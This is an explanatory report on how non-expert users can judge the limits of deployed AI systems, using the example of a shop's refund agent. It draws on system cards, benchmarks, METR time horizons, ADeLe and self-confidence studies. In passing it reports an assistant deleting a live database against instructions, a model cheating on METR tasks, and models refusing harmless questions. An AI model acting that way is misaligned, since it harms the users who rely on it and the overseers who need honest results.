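# How a user can tell what a deployed AI system can safely do

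## The problem and the ideas needed to think about it

Businesses and individuals increasingly give work to general AI systems, software that can answer letters, write code, search the web or steer a robot, depending on what the user asks. These systems come without a complete list of what they can and cannot do, and an update may change a system after its user has grown used to it. The user therefore faces the question Pulkit Verma asks in *User Driven Assessment of Adaptive Taskable AI Systems*: "How would a non-expert assess the limits and capabilities of an AI system?" Verma wrote this in Siddharth Srivastava's research group at Arizona State University, and the group has studied the question mostly with robots and planning programs.

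*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) describes an elderly couple who own a robot that learns and adapts to their home. They need to know what it can do, what their commands will bring about, and under what conditions. They can learn little of this from the name of a command. A café robot in the same paper accepts the instruction to pick up an item, but it can only do so if its arm is empty, its battery has charge and it is standing where the item is. Even then, it ends up holding the item with a probability of only 0.7; otherwise it loses its charge or nothing happens. The couple do not have a capability model, which is a readable description, like this one, of the conditions and likely outcomes of each thing a system can do.

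The established way to show that an ordinary program is safe is for a designer to write a specification and a verifier to check the finished program against a stated property, for example that a car has stopped when it reaches the end of its route. In *User-Driven Capability Assessment of Taskable AI Systems*, a conference tutorial, Srivastava and Verma ask what an AI user could use instead, since the user has no design specification, cannot read the program and may not know which property to check. Once the user sets the goal and the system works out how to reach it, "the designer is out of the loop". Verma adds in a doctoral dissertation, *Data-Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Taskable AI Systems* (2024), that even if a system had an initial specification, learning can make its functions depart from it. The system is therefore a black box to its user, who can see its inputs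 and outputs but not its inner workings, or cannot understand them.

### Making a system easy to learn to use safely

When users don't know what an AI system can safely do, Srivastava (2021), in *Unifying Principles and Metrics for Safe and Assistive AI*, places most of the burden on the system. The paper starts from the principle that a system's operators should have no trouble using it safely. An operator is anyone allowed to give the system instructions, so if a self-driving car takes directions from every passenger, a child in the back seat is an operator too. Srivastava derives four measures from the principle: how wide the group of operators is, how easily they can change the system's behaviour, which tasks it covers, and what safety guarantee comes with it. The best guarantee would be an upper bound on the expected risk under stated conditions.

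Older machines satisfy this principle because people have restricted either what the machines do or who uses them. Almost anyone can run a robot vacuum cleaner, which does one job and at worst drags a cable across the floor. An industrial robot can injure people, so factories keep them out of its working area, let only skilled engineers change what it does, and have operators watch from a safe place with a stop control. Neither restriction suits a machine whose appeal is that ordinary people can give it new tasks.

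Srivastava points out that the principle also has a loophole. Because it ignores training, the maker of a dangerous system could always reply that the injured operator was not qualified. A second principle closes the loophole by requiring that a system's operators find it easy "to learn how to use it safely". Under this principle, an operator is anyone qualified to start learning. A fifth measure covers how much that learning costs, what it requires beforehand and whether it can happen on the job. Srivastava judged that most AI systems then in use would score badly on this measure.

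The paper sets out aims but reports no experiment, and it doesn't say how to measure ease of learning. It also predates the AI systems that most people now use, which take instructions in plain language. These systems do very well on the second measure, since anybody can tell them to behave differently. They don't necessarily do well on the fifth, because a person can type a clear request without having learnt anything about whether the system will carry it out well. Srivastava proposed requiring systems of any internal design to support independent assessment from outside, especially those that learn or receive updates after deployment. Few users have this kind of support, so most have to assess systems themselves.

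### A model and the system around it

A shop owner wants an AI agent to answer customers' emails and issue refunds. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools. The shop's agent would read a message, look up the order, apply the refund policy, and then reply, issue a refund or pass the case to a person. The owner rents the model from a provider, writes the instructions, and connects the agent to the order records and the payment account. The owner knows the trade well but has no training in machine learning. The agent can make mistakes in its actions as well as its wording. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, treats their output as both a conversation and a series of actions with consequences. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, scores procedure separately from outcome, since an agent may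 be right to process a return but break policy by doing so without the customer's confirmation.

The owner has to judge the whole system, not just the model. A model is the trained network that turns inputs into outputs. A deployed AI system is the model together with its instructions, tools, memory, permissions and serving software, as the user encounters it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, illustrates the difference with GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

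The difference matters because the same model can behave in quite different ways. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes behaviour as a function, B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training), S is the scaffolding (prompts, memory, tools and interface) and C is the context (users, subject and oversight). Its example is two hypothetical medical assistants that run on the same model, so no test of M alone could tell them apart. One answers a question about a drug interaction straight away, while the other must ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything.

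An experiment by Vishwarupe and colleagues is evidence against judging the added parts separately and then combining the verdicts. They ran three models under four scaffolds, one of which was a prompt telling the model to help users check its answers. Coders rated 180 transcripts without knowing which scaffold had produced each one. They gave one model top marks for such help under that prompt, but the same prompt had no measurable effect on another model. An instruction that works for a friend's refund agent may therefore do nothing for the owner's if the two run on different models.

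Faults can also arise from how the parts interact. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current and a technician follows it, although no single component has obviously failed. The shop's agent could make the same error if last year's refund policy were still in a folder it can search.

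### Capability, behaviour, reliability and tendency

Behaviour is what a system does on a given input in a given setting. A capability is what it can do over a range of tasks, and nobody can observe one directly. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) treats capability as a latent property, which an evaluator infers from how success varies with task difficulty. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful display. If the agent mishandles one refund, it may lack the ability or may have failed to use it that time, and if it handles one well, the owner has learnt only that it sometimes can.

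Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs, as distinct from how often it succeeds on average. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much the two can differ even in the best current models. Their 544 prompts are easy for people (one asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them) and come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each (sixteen answers), their average fell to 85.8%.

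If a model erred at random on 3% of tries, it would get through sixteen in a row without an error only about 61% of the time. The real figure is much higher, so the errors must cluster on particular prompts. This helps users in one way, because clustered errors can be found and avoided, but someone who happens to try other prompts will see a nearly faultless system. The error rates do not apply to a shop's inbox, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from prompts that at least one earlier model had failed.

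*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows its account of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields. Consistency means that repeated runs of the same task turn out alike. Robustness means that performance holds up when a tool times out or a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Predictability means that the agent's stated confidence tracks how often it is right, so its user knows when to check. These properties are separate from capability, so a limited agent can be more dependable within its limits than a very able one. For refunds, the owner might sensibly prefer the limited but dependable agent. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

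*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates capabilities, what a system can do, from propensities, what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out that a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but favours one gender or age group will keep making poor assignments, although it is able to make good ones. More capability generally helps with a task, whereas a tendency can be too strong or too weak. A refund agent that is too inclined to please customers will pay claims the policy excludes, even if it understands the policy perfectly, and an overcautious one will turn away honest customers. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted a model's success better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone, though they worked with models whose tendencies they had deliberately shifted.

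### Why nobody has the full list of limits

A manufacturer can label a ladder with its maximum load because engineers first chose that load, then calculated what would bear it and tested the result against the calculation. Safety in aerospace, rail and nuclear power depends on the same sequence, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu et al., 2026). Engineers in those industries build to precise specifications, can identify hazards systematically, and expect the same inputs to produce the same outputs.

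Developers build general AI models in the opposite order. They give a network huge amounts of text, images and other data and a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text. An algorithm then adjusts the strengths of the network's connections until its predictions improve. No one writes down how to handle a refund, or where the ability to handle one should stop. Lee and colleagues write that capabilities are "discovered after training", so the developer has to look for them much as an outsider would, but with better access and more money.

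The search for what a system can and cannot do is never complete. Bengio and colleagues report that there is no comprehensive, continuously updated account of AI capabilities and no agreed way to classify them. Results also depend on the examples and wording a tester chooses, which makes it very hard to prove that a system *cannot* do something. The capability boundary, the line between the tasks a system does well enough and those it does not, is also irregular, so a tester cannot safely infer the whole boundary from results on a few tasks. Models that excel at advanced mathematics still miscount objects in a picture, and visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues recorded.

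Even a developer who understood the model perfectly could not give the shop owner a complete list of the refund agent's limits. The owner created the agent by connecting the model to a particular policy, a set of order records and a payment account, and the provider has never seen that combination. The provider may also update the model without the owner's consent. Pan and colleagues therefore tie any claim of reliability to a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and evidence from the exact configuration in use. When the configuration changes, the evidence may no longer apply. Such a claim covers much less than a list of all limits would, but an owner can hope to establish one for a few kinds of email.

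### What "safely" means for a user

Every AI system sometimes fails. A system does a task safely, in the sense a user needs, when its failures are rare enough, mild enough or reversible enough for that user. Engineers apply a similar standard when they write a safety case, a structured argument for putting a system into service. As Lee and colleagues explain, a safety case shows that a system is acceptably safe for a specific purpose and operating context. The same refund agent could be safe enough for a stationer but not for a jeweller, because a mistaken refund would usually cost the jeweller more.

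Frequency and severity both have to enter the judgement. Rabanser and colleagues combine them in a formula:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × E(severity, given a violation)

P is the probability that the agent breaks a rule on a task, and E is the average severity when it does, with 0.25 for a minor violation and 1 for a grave one. The formula gives a score of 0.99 both to an agent that commits a grave violation in one task out of a hundred and to one that commits a minor violation in four out of a hundred. Many owners would accept the second agent but not the first. For a similar reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, where good results on other measures could hide a rare disaster.

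Whether an agent's mistake can be undone depends on what the agent is allowed to do. The owner can delete a bad draft, but may not recover money sent to the wrong person. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. A system that only answers questions can also cause harm. Air Canada ended up in a legal dispute, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that it lacks support for an answer and passes the matter to a person. Referring a confusing claim to the owner takes some time but does no damage.

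Before releasing a powerful model, AI developers test whether it could contribute to a catastrophe, and they call this "safety" too. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Such tests concern harm to society at large, often harm that someone intends to cause. The shop owner's customers mostly want refunds, and a model that passes every test for catastrophic risk can still refund the same order twice.

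## What the provider, published tests and the system itself say about its limits

Before the refund agent starts answering customers, the shop owner can read what the provider has published, look up the model's test results, and ask the agent what it can do. This takes little effort, but most of the information concerns the model on its own, tests written by other people, or a different product, so the owner has to work out how much of it applies to refunds.

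### What providers publish

The nearest thing to a manual for an AI system is usually its system card, a report in which the developer describes the system and the tests it ran before release. ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites on a user's behalf, has one. OpenAI's tests of the agent covered compliance with usage policies, jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards), invented facts, fairness, weapons, hacking and autonomy. Those tests help a reader worried about catastrophe or abuse, but they don't cover how often the agent pays the wrong person, which a shopkeeper would want to know.

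Cards for agents are also rare. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. Only four had a system card for the agent itself. The others had, at best, documents about the underlying model, which leave out the tools, memory and instructions around it. Of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 were empty, and 25 agents had no published internal safety results. An empty entry means that the researchers found nothing public, so a company may have run tests without publishing the results. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four companies made substantive comments.

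The kind of product a shop would probably buy had the highest share of blank safety entries. Several software companies sell platforms on which a business builds its own agent from templates, connects it to customer records and sets it to act whenever an email arrives. Staufer and colleagues found 66% of the safety entries blank for these platforms, compared with 44% for chat assistants. Their makers mostly treat safety as a matter of data security and legal compliance. HubSpot, for example, holds security certificates for its Breeze agents and has had outsiders try to break into them, but it published neither the method nor the results of those tests.

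The documents are more useful on controls. By default, Breeze prompts a person to approve actions, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but none for four agents that act autonomously, including Breeze. These facts help the owner judge whether they could catch a wrong refund before the money leaves the account, and they don't depend on test questions.

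A second survey, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), rated the transparency of 13 companies that build the models. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Some of that fall may come from changes in the survey, which added new indicators and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But scores also fell for companies in the previous edition, including Meta by 29 points and OpenAI by 14. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

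This ranking is a poor way for the owner to choose a model, because 34 of the indicators concern the data, labour and computing power used to build the model, which make little difference to a refund. It matters more to a user that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model trained on the test questions can score well on them without being able to do similar tasks that weren't in its training data. Wan and colleagues also found that companies often gave too little detail for an outsider to repeat their evaluations. A document can also go out of date. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine providers on what they disclose about models after release, and they averaged 44.4% of the available points.

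### What European law will require

Under the European Union's AI Act, every high-risk AI system will have to come with instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13*, the consolidated text as of July 2026, requires these to be concise, complete, correct and clear to the "deployer", the person or organisation that uses the system. They must state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. They must also cover risks from foreseeable misuse, human oversight measures, the maintenance the system needs (including software updates) and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret its logs. Where appropriate, they must report how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

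If such a document existed for the refund agent, it might give one error rate for claims in English and a higher one for claims in Polish, and include a warning that accuracy drops when a customer has paid partly with a gift card. It would be far more useful than a system card because its error rates would apply to a specific use and to conditions the owner can recognise.

Providers do not have to supply it yet. An amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, and the National Law Review reports that it moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The delay is partly because the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October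 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

The refund agent would probably fall outside the rule even then. The stand-alone uses that count as high-risk include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and refunding a purchase doesn't resemble any of them. If the same owner bought a system to sift job applications, its provider would have to give the shop a full set of instructions from December 2027. The owner can still use Article 13 as a list of questions for the refund agent's supplier, but the supplier doesn't have to answer them.

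### Why an average score does not predict a particular task

Providers are much more willing to publish benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking them, and the headline figure is usually the average. An average of 90% could come from a system that succeeds nine times out of ten at every kind of task, or from one that always succeeds at nine kinds and always fails at the tenth. If the tenth kind is refunds, the shop can't use the average to judge whether the system can handle them.

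METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page by a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, covers an agent running GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate was therefore near a half, but on about two thirds of the tasks, a user who repeated the task would have got the same result each time.

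*Humanity's First Exam*, the test of easy questions, suggests that what people find hard is a poor guide to what an agent will get wrong. Kelly and colleagues had four people attempt every candidate question and compared their results with the models' across 19 types of question. The correlation was −0.64, so models tended to do better on the types that people did worse on. People did worst at logical deduction, which models nearly always got right. Models were weak at counting objects and reading text in images, which people find easy. The comparison is rough, because the question writers had chosen questions to trip models up, and the people and the models faced partly different sets. Even so, the owner's agent may apply a six-clause returns policy correctly and then misread the order number in a customer's photograph of a receipt. The nine best models scored between 83% and 97% for consistency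 on text-only questions, but between 64% and 89% on questions with pictures.

The consistency score is much stricter than an average, and its arithmetic explains why. Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times. If a model was right c times, they took the probability that four runs drawn at random from the six would all be right:

consistency on one question = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four runs from the c correct ones, and C(6, 4) is 15. Each group's score was the product of its four variants' scores. Suppose a model answers three variants correctly on all six runs and the fourth on five of them. It has been right 23 times out of 24, or about 96% of the time, but the fourth variant scores only 5/15, so the whole group scores 33%.

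This is why models with similar scores on an ordinary leaderboard can differ widely in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries, and 29.4 points behind on consistency. A few of those points came from refusals to answer harmless questions, which counted as failures. The single-try score is the relevant one for an owner who wants to know how the system will handle the next email, and the strict consistency score would be too pessimistic. The strict score is closer to what matters if the owner wants a whole week of routine claims to pass without a mistake.

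Kelly and colleagues also found that, among the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the groups with any failure had failures on just one of the four variants, and the model answered the other three correctly on every run. So a published example of an agent handling a late-delivery claim does not show that it will handle the same claim with the clauses in another order. About 8% of the wrong answers could be traced to the model answering the familiar version of a question and overlooking the detail that had changed. An agent could make the same mistake with a refund request that looks routine except for one line, such as a request to pay the money to a different card.

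### The same model under different settings

A published score also depends on the settings the tester used. Kelly and colleagues gave the models no tools and no standing instructions, and ranked them at the highest reasoning effort tested. Reasoning effort controls how much text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers, and customers often pay for that text. At low effort, the consistency score fell from 67.6% to 35.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 80.5% to 63.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 44.7% at high effort and 8% when it produced no reasoning.

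The effect varied too much between models and tasks for a simple correction to work. Gemini 4 Neon scored almost the same at low effort as at its highest. Gemini 4 Carbon lost 42.4 points on arithmetic, sorting and rule-following but only 3.1 on questions about pictures. Following rules is a large part of a refund agent's job, so an owner who chooses a model by its ranking and then runs it on a low-effort setting may get a considerably worse system than the one that was ranked. The provider or the platform may already have chosen the setting, so it's worth asking which one the product uses and looking for a score at that setting.

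### Time horizons

METR reports a different kind of figure, an estimate of how difficult a task an agent can manage. It pays experienced programmers and security specialists to do tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent several times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve that gives the probability of success for each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is defined the same way. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, and METR warns readers not to mistake the horizon for the time an agent can work alone.

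Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons for recent models, taken from METR's data file as of 6 October 2026. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
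| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% shortens the longest task a model can manage by a factor of four to ten. It can also change how models rank. Claude Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, although the intervals overlap so much that the reversal may be chance. The 80% horizon, in the second column, is more useful to someone who wants to hand over work without checking it.

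Even an 80% horizon allows one failure in five, which is too many for a shop's refunds. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. An 80% horizon of an hour also doesn't show that an agent can easily handle a refund that takes a person five minutes. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can mark them. METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, and it found that agents did worse on messier tasks. A refund request can be messy, since the customer's email may refer to an earlier phone call, contradict the order record and leave it unclear what the customer wants.

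METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and that includes the 50% figure for Claude Mythos Preview. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated on some of the tasks. Its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of the three robust. The estimates also depend on statistical choices. In another report, METR (2026) explained that correcting one modelling mistake had cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The figures give a fair idea of how fast agents are improving at software work, but they can't support a decision about a particular agent in a shop.

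### Matching a task's demands to a model's abilities

A method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels) addresses the weakness of averages. Researchers at Microsoft, Princeton University and the Universitat Politècnica de València developed it to predict whether a model will succeed at a task that is new to it. Microsoft describes the method in *ADeLe* and an earlier post, *Predicting and explaining AI model performance*.

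The first step is to rate a task's demands on 18 scales, each of which runs from 0 to 5 and has a written rubric. Some scales cover mental abilities such as attention and reasoning, some areas of knowledge, and a few other features such as how common the task is on the internet. A simple sum might rate 1 for formal knowledge, and a problem that needs advanced expertise might rate 5. The team rated 16,000 examples from 20 existing benchmarks and found that AI models could apply the rubrics reliably.

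The team then profiles the model by running it on the rated examples and plotting, for each ability, how its success rate falls as the demand rises. The model's score for an ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Finally, the team compares the model's profile with that of a new task. If the task demands more of some ability than the model has, ADeLe predicts failure and identifies the ability on which the model falls short. The team can also train a separate program, called an assessor, to predict success or failure from the two profiles.

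Suppose, hypothetically, that a disputed refund demands level 2 reading comprehension, level 3 reasoning and level 4 knowledge of consumer law, and that a model scores 4.5, 4 and 3 on these. The owner would expect the model to struggle with the law, and could add the relevant rules to its instructions or have the agent pass such disputes on. An average score would not reveal this weakness. The owner would also need the model's scores to exceed the demands by some margin, because a model succeeds only about half the time when the two are equal.

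Microsoft reports that the predictions were about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, which it says beats older methods. That figure counts correct predictions of success as well as failure, so it isn't the chance of spotting a failure in advance. If a model succeeds at 80% of tasks, a forecaster who always predicts success is right 80% of the time but never spots a failure. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B are also old by now. The ratings did explain some confusing benchmark results, though. A civil-service exam meant to test logical reasoning turned out to need specialised knowledge too, and the same model could score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on a more demanding one.

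A lay user could probably rate the tasks but would need help profiling the model. AI models can apply the rubrics, so the owner could have one rate fifty typical emails without understanding the scales in detail. Profiling the model is harder because someone has to run it through the rated examples, so the owner would depend on a provider or researcher to publish a profile of the version in use. The published profiles cover 15 models and describe each on its own, without the shop's policy, order records and payment account. Microsoft suggests using ADeLe for research, policymaking and security audits, and neither of its articles on ADeLe reports a trial with ordinary users.

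### Asking the system about itself

The easiest test is to ask the agent how confident it is. If it could predict its own failures, the owner would need no rubric or benchmark, because the agent could issue the refunds it was sure of and leave the others. Rabanser and colleagues call this property predictability. It has two parts, and an agent can have one without the other.

Calibration means that stated confidence matches the actual success rate, so claims marked 80% are right about 80% of the time. Discrimination means giving higher confidence to the tasks the system gets right than to those it gets wrong. For example, suppose two agents each decide ten refund claims, six correctly and four wrongly. The first reports 60% confidence in every decision. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the owner choose which decisions to check. The second reports 95% for the six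 correct decisions and 85% for the four mistakes. Its average confidence is 91%, but only 60% of its decisions are right, so it is badly overconfident. However, it discriminates perfectly, so an owner who checked every decision below 90% would catch all four mistakes.

Researchers commonly measure discrimination with AUROC. They pair every success with every failure, which makes 24 pairs here, and calculate the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence, counting ties as half. The first agent scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and the second scores 1. If the second agent had been 99% confident in one of its mistakes, that mistake would have outranked all six correct decisions, and the agent's score would have dropped to 18/24, or 0.75.

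Discrimination is more valuable to a user than calibration, because a user who knows that an agent is overconfident can easily correct for it. The owner can learn to treat "85%" from this agent as a warning. But that requires a record of past decisions and their outcomes, which the owner does not have before any trial.

In the first experiment of *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. All the models overestimated their success rate, but most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. Larger and newer models were not generally better at this, although successive Claude models did improve.

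Barkan and colleagues' second experiment is closer to the owner's problem because mistakes cost money. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, each of which earned a dollar if the model succeeded and lost a dollar if it failed. They chose the contracts so that the model could complete half of them. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only those it could complete would earn an average of 50 cents per offer. Before each decision, the model saw the outcomes of all the contracts it had already accepted. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the offers by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and earned roughly nothing.

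Claude Sonnet 3.5 had become more selective and so made better use of its modest ability to tell good contracts from bad, but that ability had not improved. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, so the losses came from errors in those estimates. If the same holds for refunds, showing an agent its past mistakes may make it refer more cases to the owner, though not necessarily the right ones.

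In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave models 499 longer tasks, in which they had to fix faults in real software and could take up to 70 actions. After each action, the researchers asked the model to estimate the probability that it would eventually succeed. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, although the researchers had expected estimates to improve as models learnt more about the task. Of the ten models, only GPT-4o, the weakest, became substantially less overconfident. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others. Several of the Sonnet models were better at telling their successes from their failures after reviewing their finished answer, which suggests that an owner who wants a confidence figure should ask for it at that point.

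The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the exact figures are about a year out of date. All the tasks involved programming. In the first two experiments, the researchers had to switch off the models' private reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task before estimating its chances. They didn't test people on the same tasks, but Barkan and colleagues cite a study by Cash and others in which models judged their own answers to trivia questions about as well as people judged theirs, or better. So a new employee's assurance that a claim looks fine may deserve no more trust than the agent's.

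Results are better when the question is about knowledge. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, asked models to list everything they knew about a topic and checked whether they stopped too early, carried on too long or recalled the right amount. All the models they tested could judge how much they knew once they were large enough. This doesn't show that a model can predict whether a refund will go through correctly, which also depends on the order records, the payment system and what the customer meant.

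A confident tone is weak evidence that a reply is right if the model rarely hedges, though an owner who hasn't asked for a numerical confidence estimate may be tempted to rely on it. Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 39% of their wrong answers, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. The researchers did not count hedges in correct answers, so it is unclear whether a doubtful reply is more likely to be wrong.

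A model can also reason correctly and still give the wrong answer. Kelly and colleagues recorded 132 cases in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple text procedure, 111 of them from the smallest, fastest models. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer. An owner who agrees with every line of an agent's reasoning about a claim therefore still has to check the amount it refunded.

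## What people conclude from trying a system out, and where they go wrong

Most people find out what an AI system can do by using it. A shop owner might give an AI agent a dozen old customer emails, read its replies and decide from them which jobs to hand over. The owner could misjudge the replies, or wrongly infer from them how the agent will handle new emails.

### How people test

Users call this kind of informal testing "vibe-testing". Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers from social media for *From Feelings to Metrics*, and 82% had done it. They mostly tried tasks from their own work and compared two models' answers side by side. Nearly all (92%) judged the answers on correctness, 59% on clarity and 41% on fit with their way of working. Only about three of the 51 had no technical background, and almost half were AI experts, so the survey provides little evidence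 about how non-technical users test.

Itzhak and colleagues also analysed 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, forums, news sites and YouTube. They found that testers adapt both what they ask and how they judge the answer. For example, testers differ in how much background they give the model, and a patient explanation that one wants can be tiresome to another.

To see how much this matters, the researchers invented four users with different levels of programming skill. They took 100 problems from a programming benchmark and had a language model rewrite each problem the way each user might have phrased it. Other language models judged which of two answers would suit the user better. A correct answer always beat an incorrect one, so the user's preferences decided the result only when both answers were right or both were wrong. The table shows the share of problems on which GPT-5.1 beat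 GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model.

| Imagined user | Original wording | Neutral rewording | Personalised wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

In the first column, all four users ask the same questions and differ only in what they consider a good answer. That difference alone moves GPT-5.1 from losing almost every time to winning nine times in ten. GPT-5.1 tended to give short answers that went straight to the solution, while the smaller model wrote like a tutor. GPT-5.1 did far better with the beginner when the question made clear that a beginner was asking. Neutral rewording had almost no effect, so the improvement came from what the new wording added.

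The size of the effect is uncertain. Human judges agreed well with the AI judges on the original questions, but the check on personalised questions was small and inconclusive. The rewriting also changed each question's length, context and constraints at once, and it had much less effect on the comparison between the study's two Qwen models. Still, the model that does best on a tidy test question such as "Customer wants a refund for a late parcel, what do we do?" may not be the one that best handles the emails the shop owner's customers actually send.

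People without training in AI also tend to test haphazardly. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues gave non-experts a chatbot design tool that let them test their instructions systematically, but the participants tried things as they occurred to them. They generalised too readily and expected the chatbot to take instructions as a person would. An owner who tests this way sees one bad reply, rewords the instructions until it improves, and moves on without checking whether the new wording has spoilt replies that used to be good. *Botender* (2025), a tool for online communities that build a shared bot, is meant to counter such narrow testing by showing users situations they might not have thought of.

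### From one answer to the next

Nobody can try a system on every task, so people generalise from the tasks they have seen it do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan call the rule people follow the human generalization function. It describes how seeing a model's answer to one question changes how likely a person thinks the model is to answer another correctly. Someone who sees a model solve a college physics problem will probably expect it to manage school arithmetic, but may not change their mind about how well it understands Japanese literature.

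Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples of such updates in an online survey. Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw a model's answer to a different question, and then revised the estimate or left it alone. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, covering subjects such as law, mathematics and logic puzzles. People didn't change their estimates for most random pairs of questions, so the researchers trained a small language model to find pairs that would change them, and sampled more of those. The trained model could predict updates fairly well from the text of the questions (with an AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing), which means people generalise in regular ways.

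These habits can make a more capable system the worse choice. Suppose the shop receives 100 emails a week: 60 questions about deliveries, 10 disputed claims and 30 requests for partial refunds. Agent A can answer the delivery questions and nothing else. Agent B can also settle the disputed claims, but it gets every partial refund wrong. B is at least as good as A on every email.

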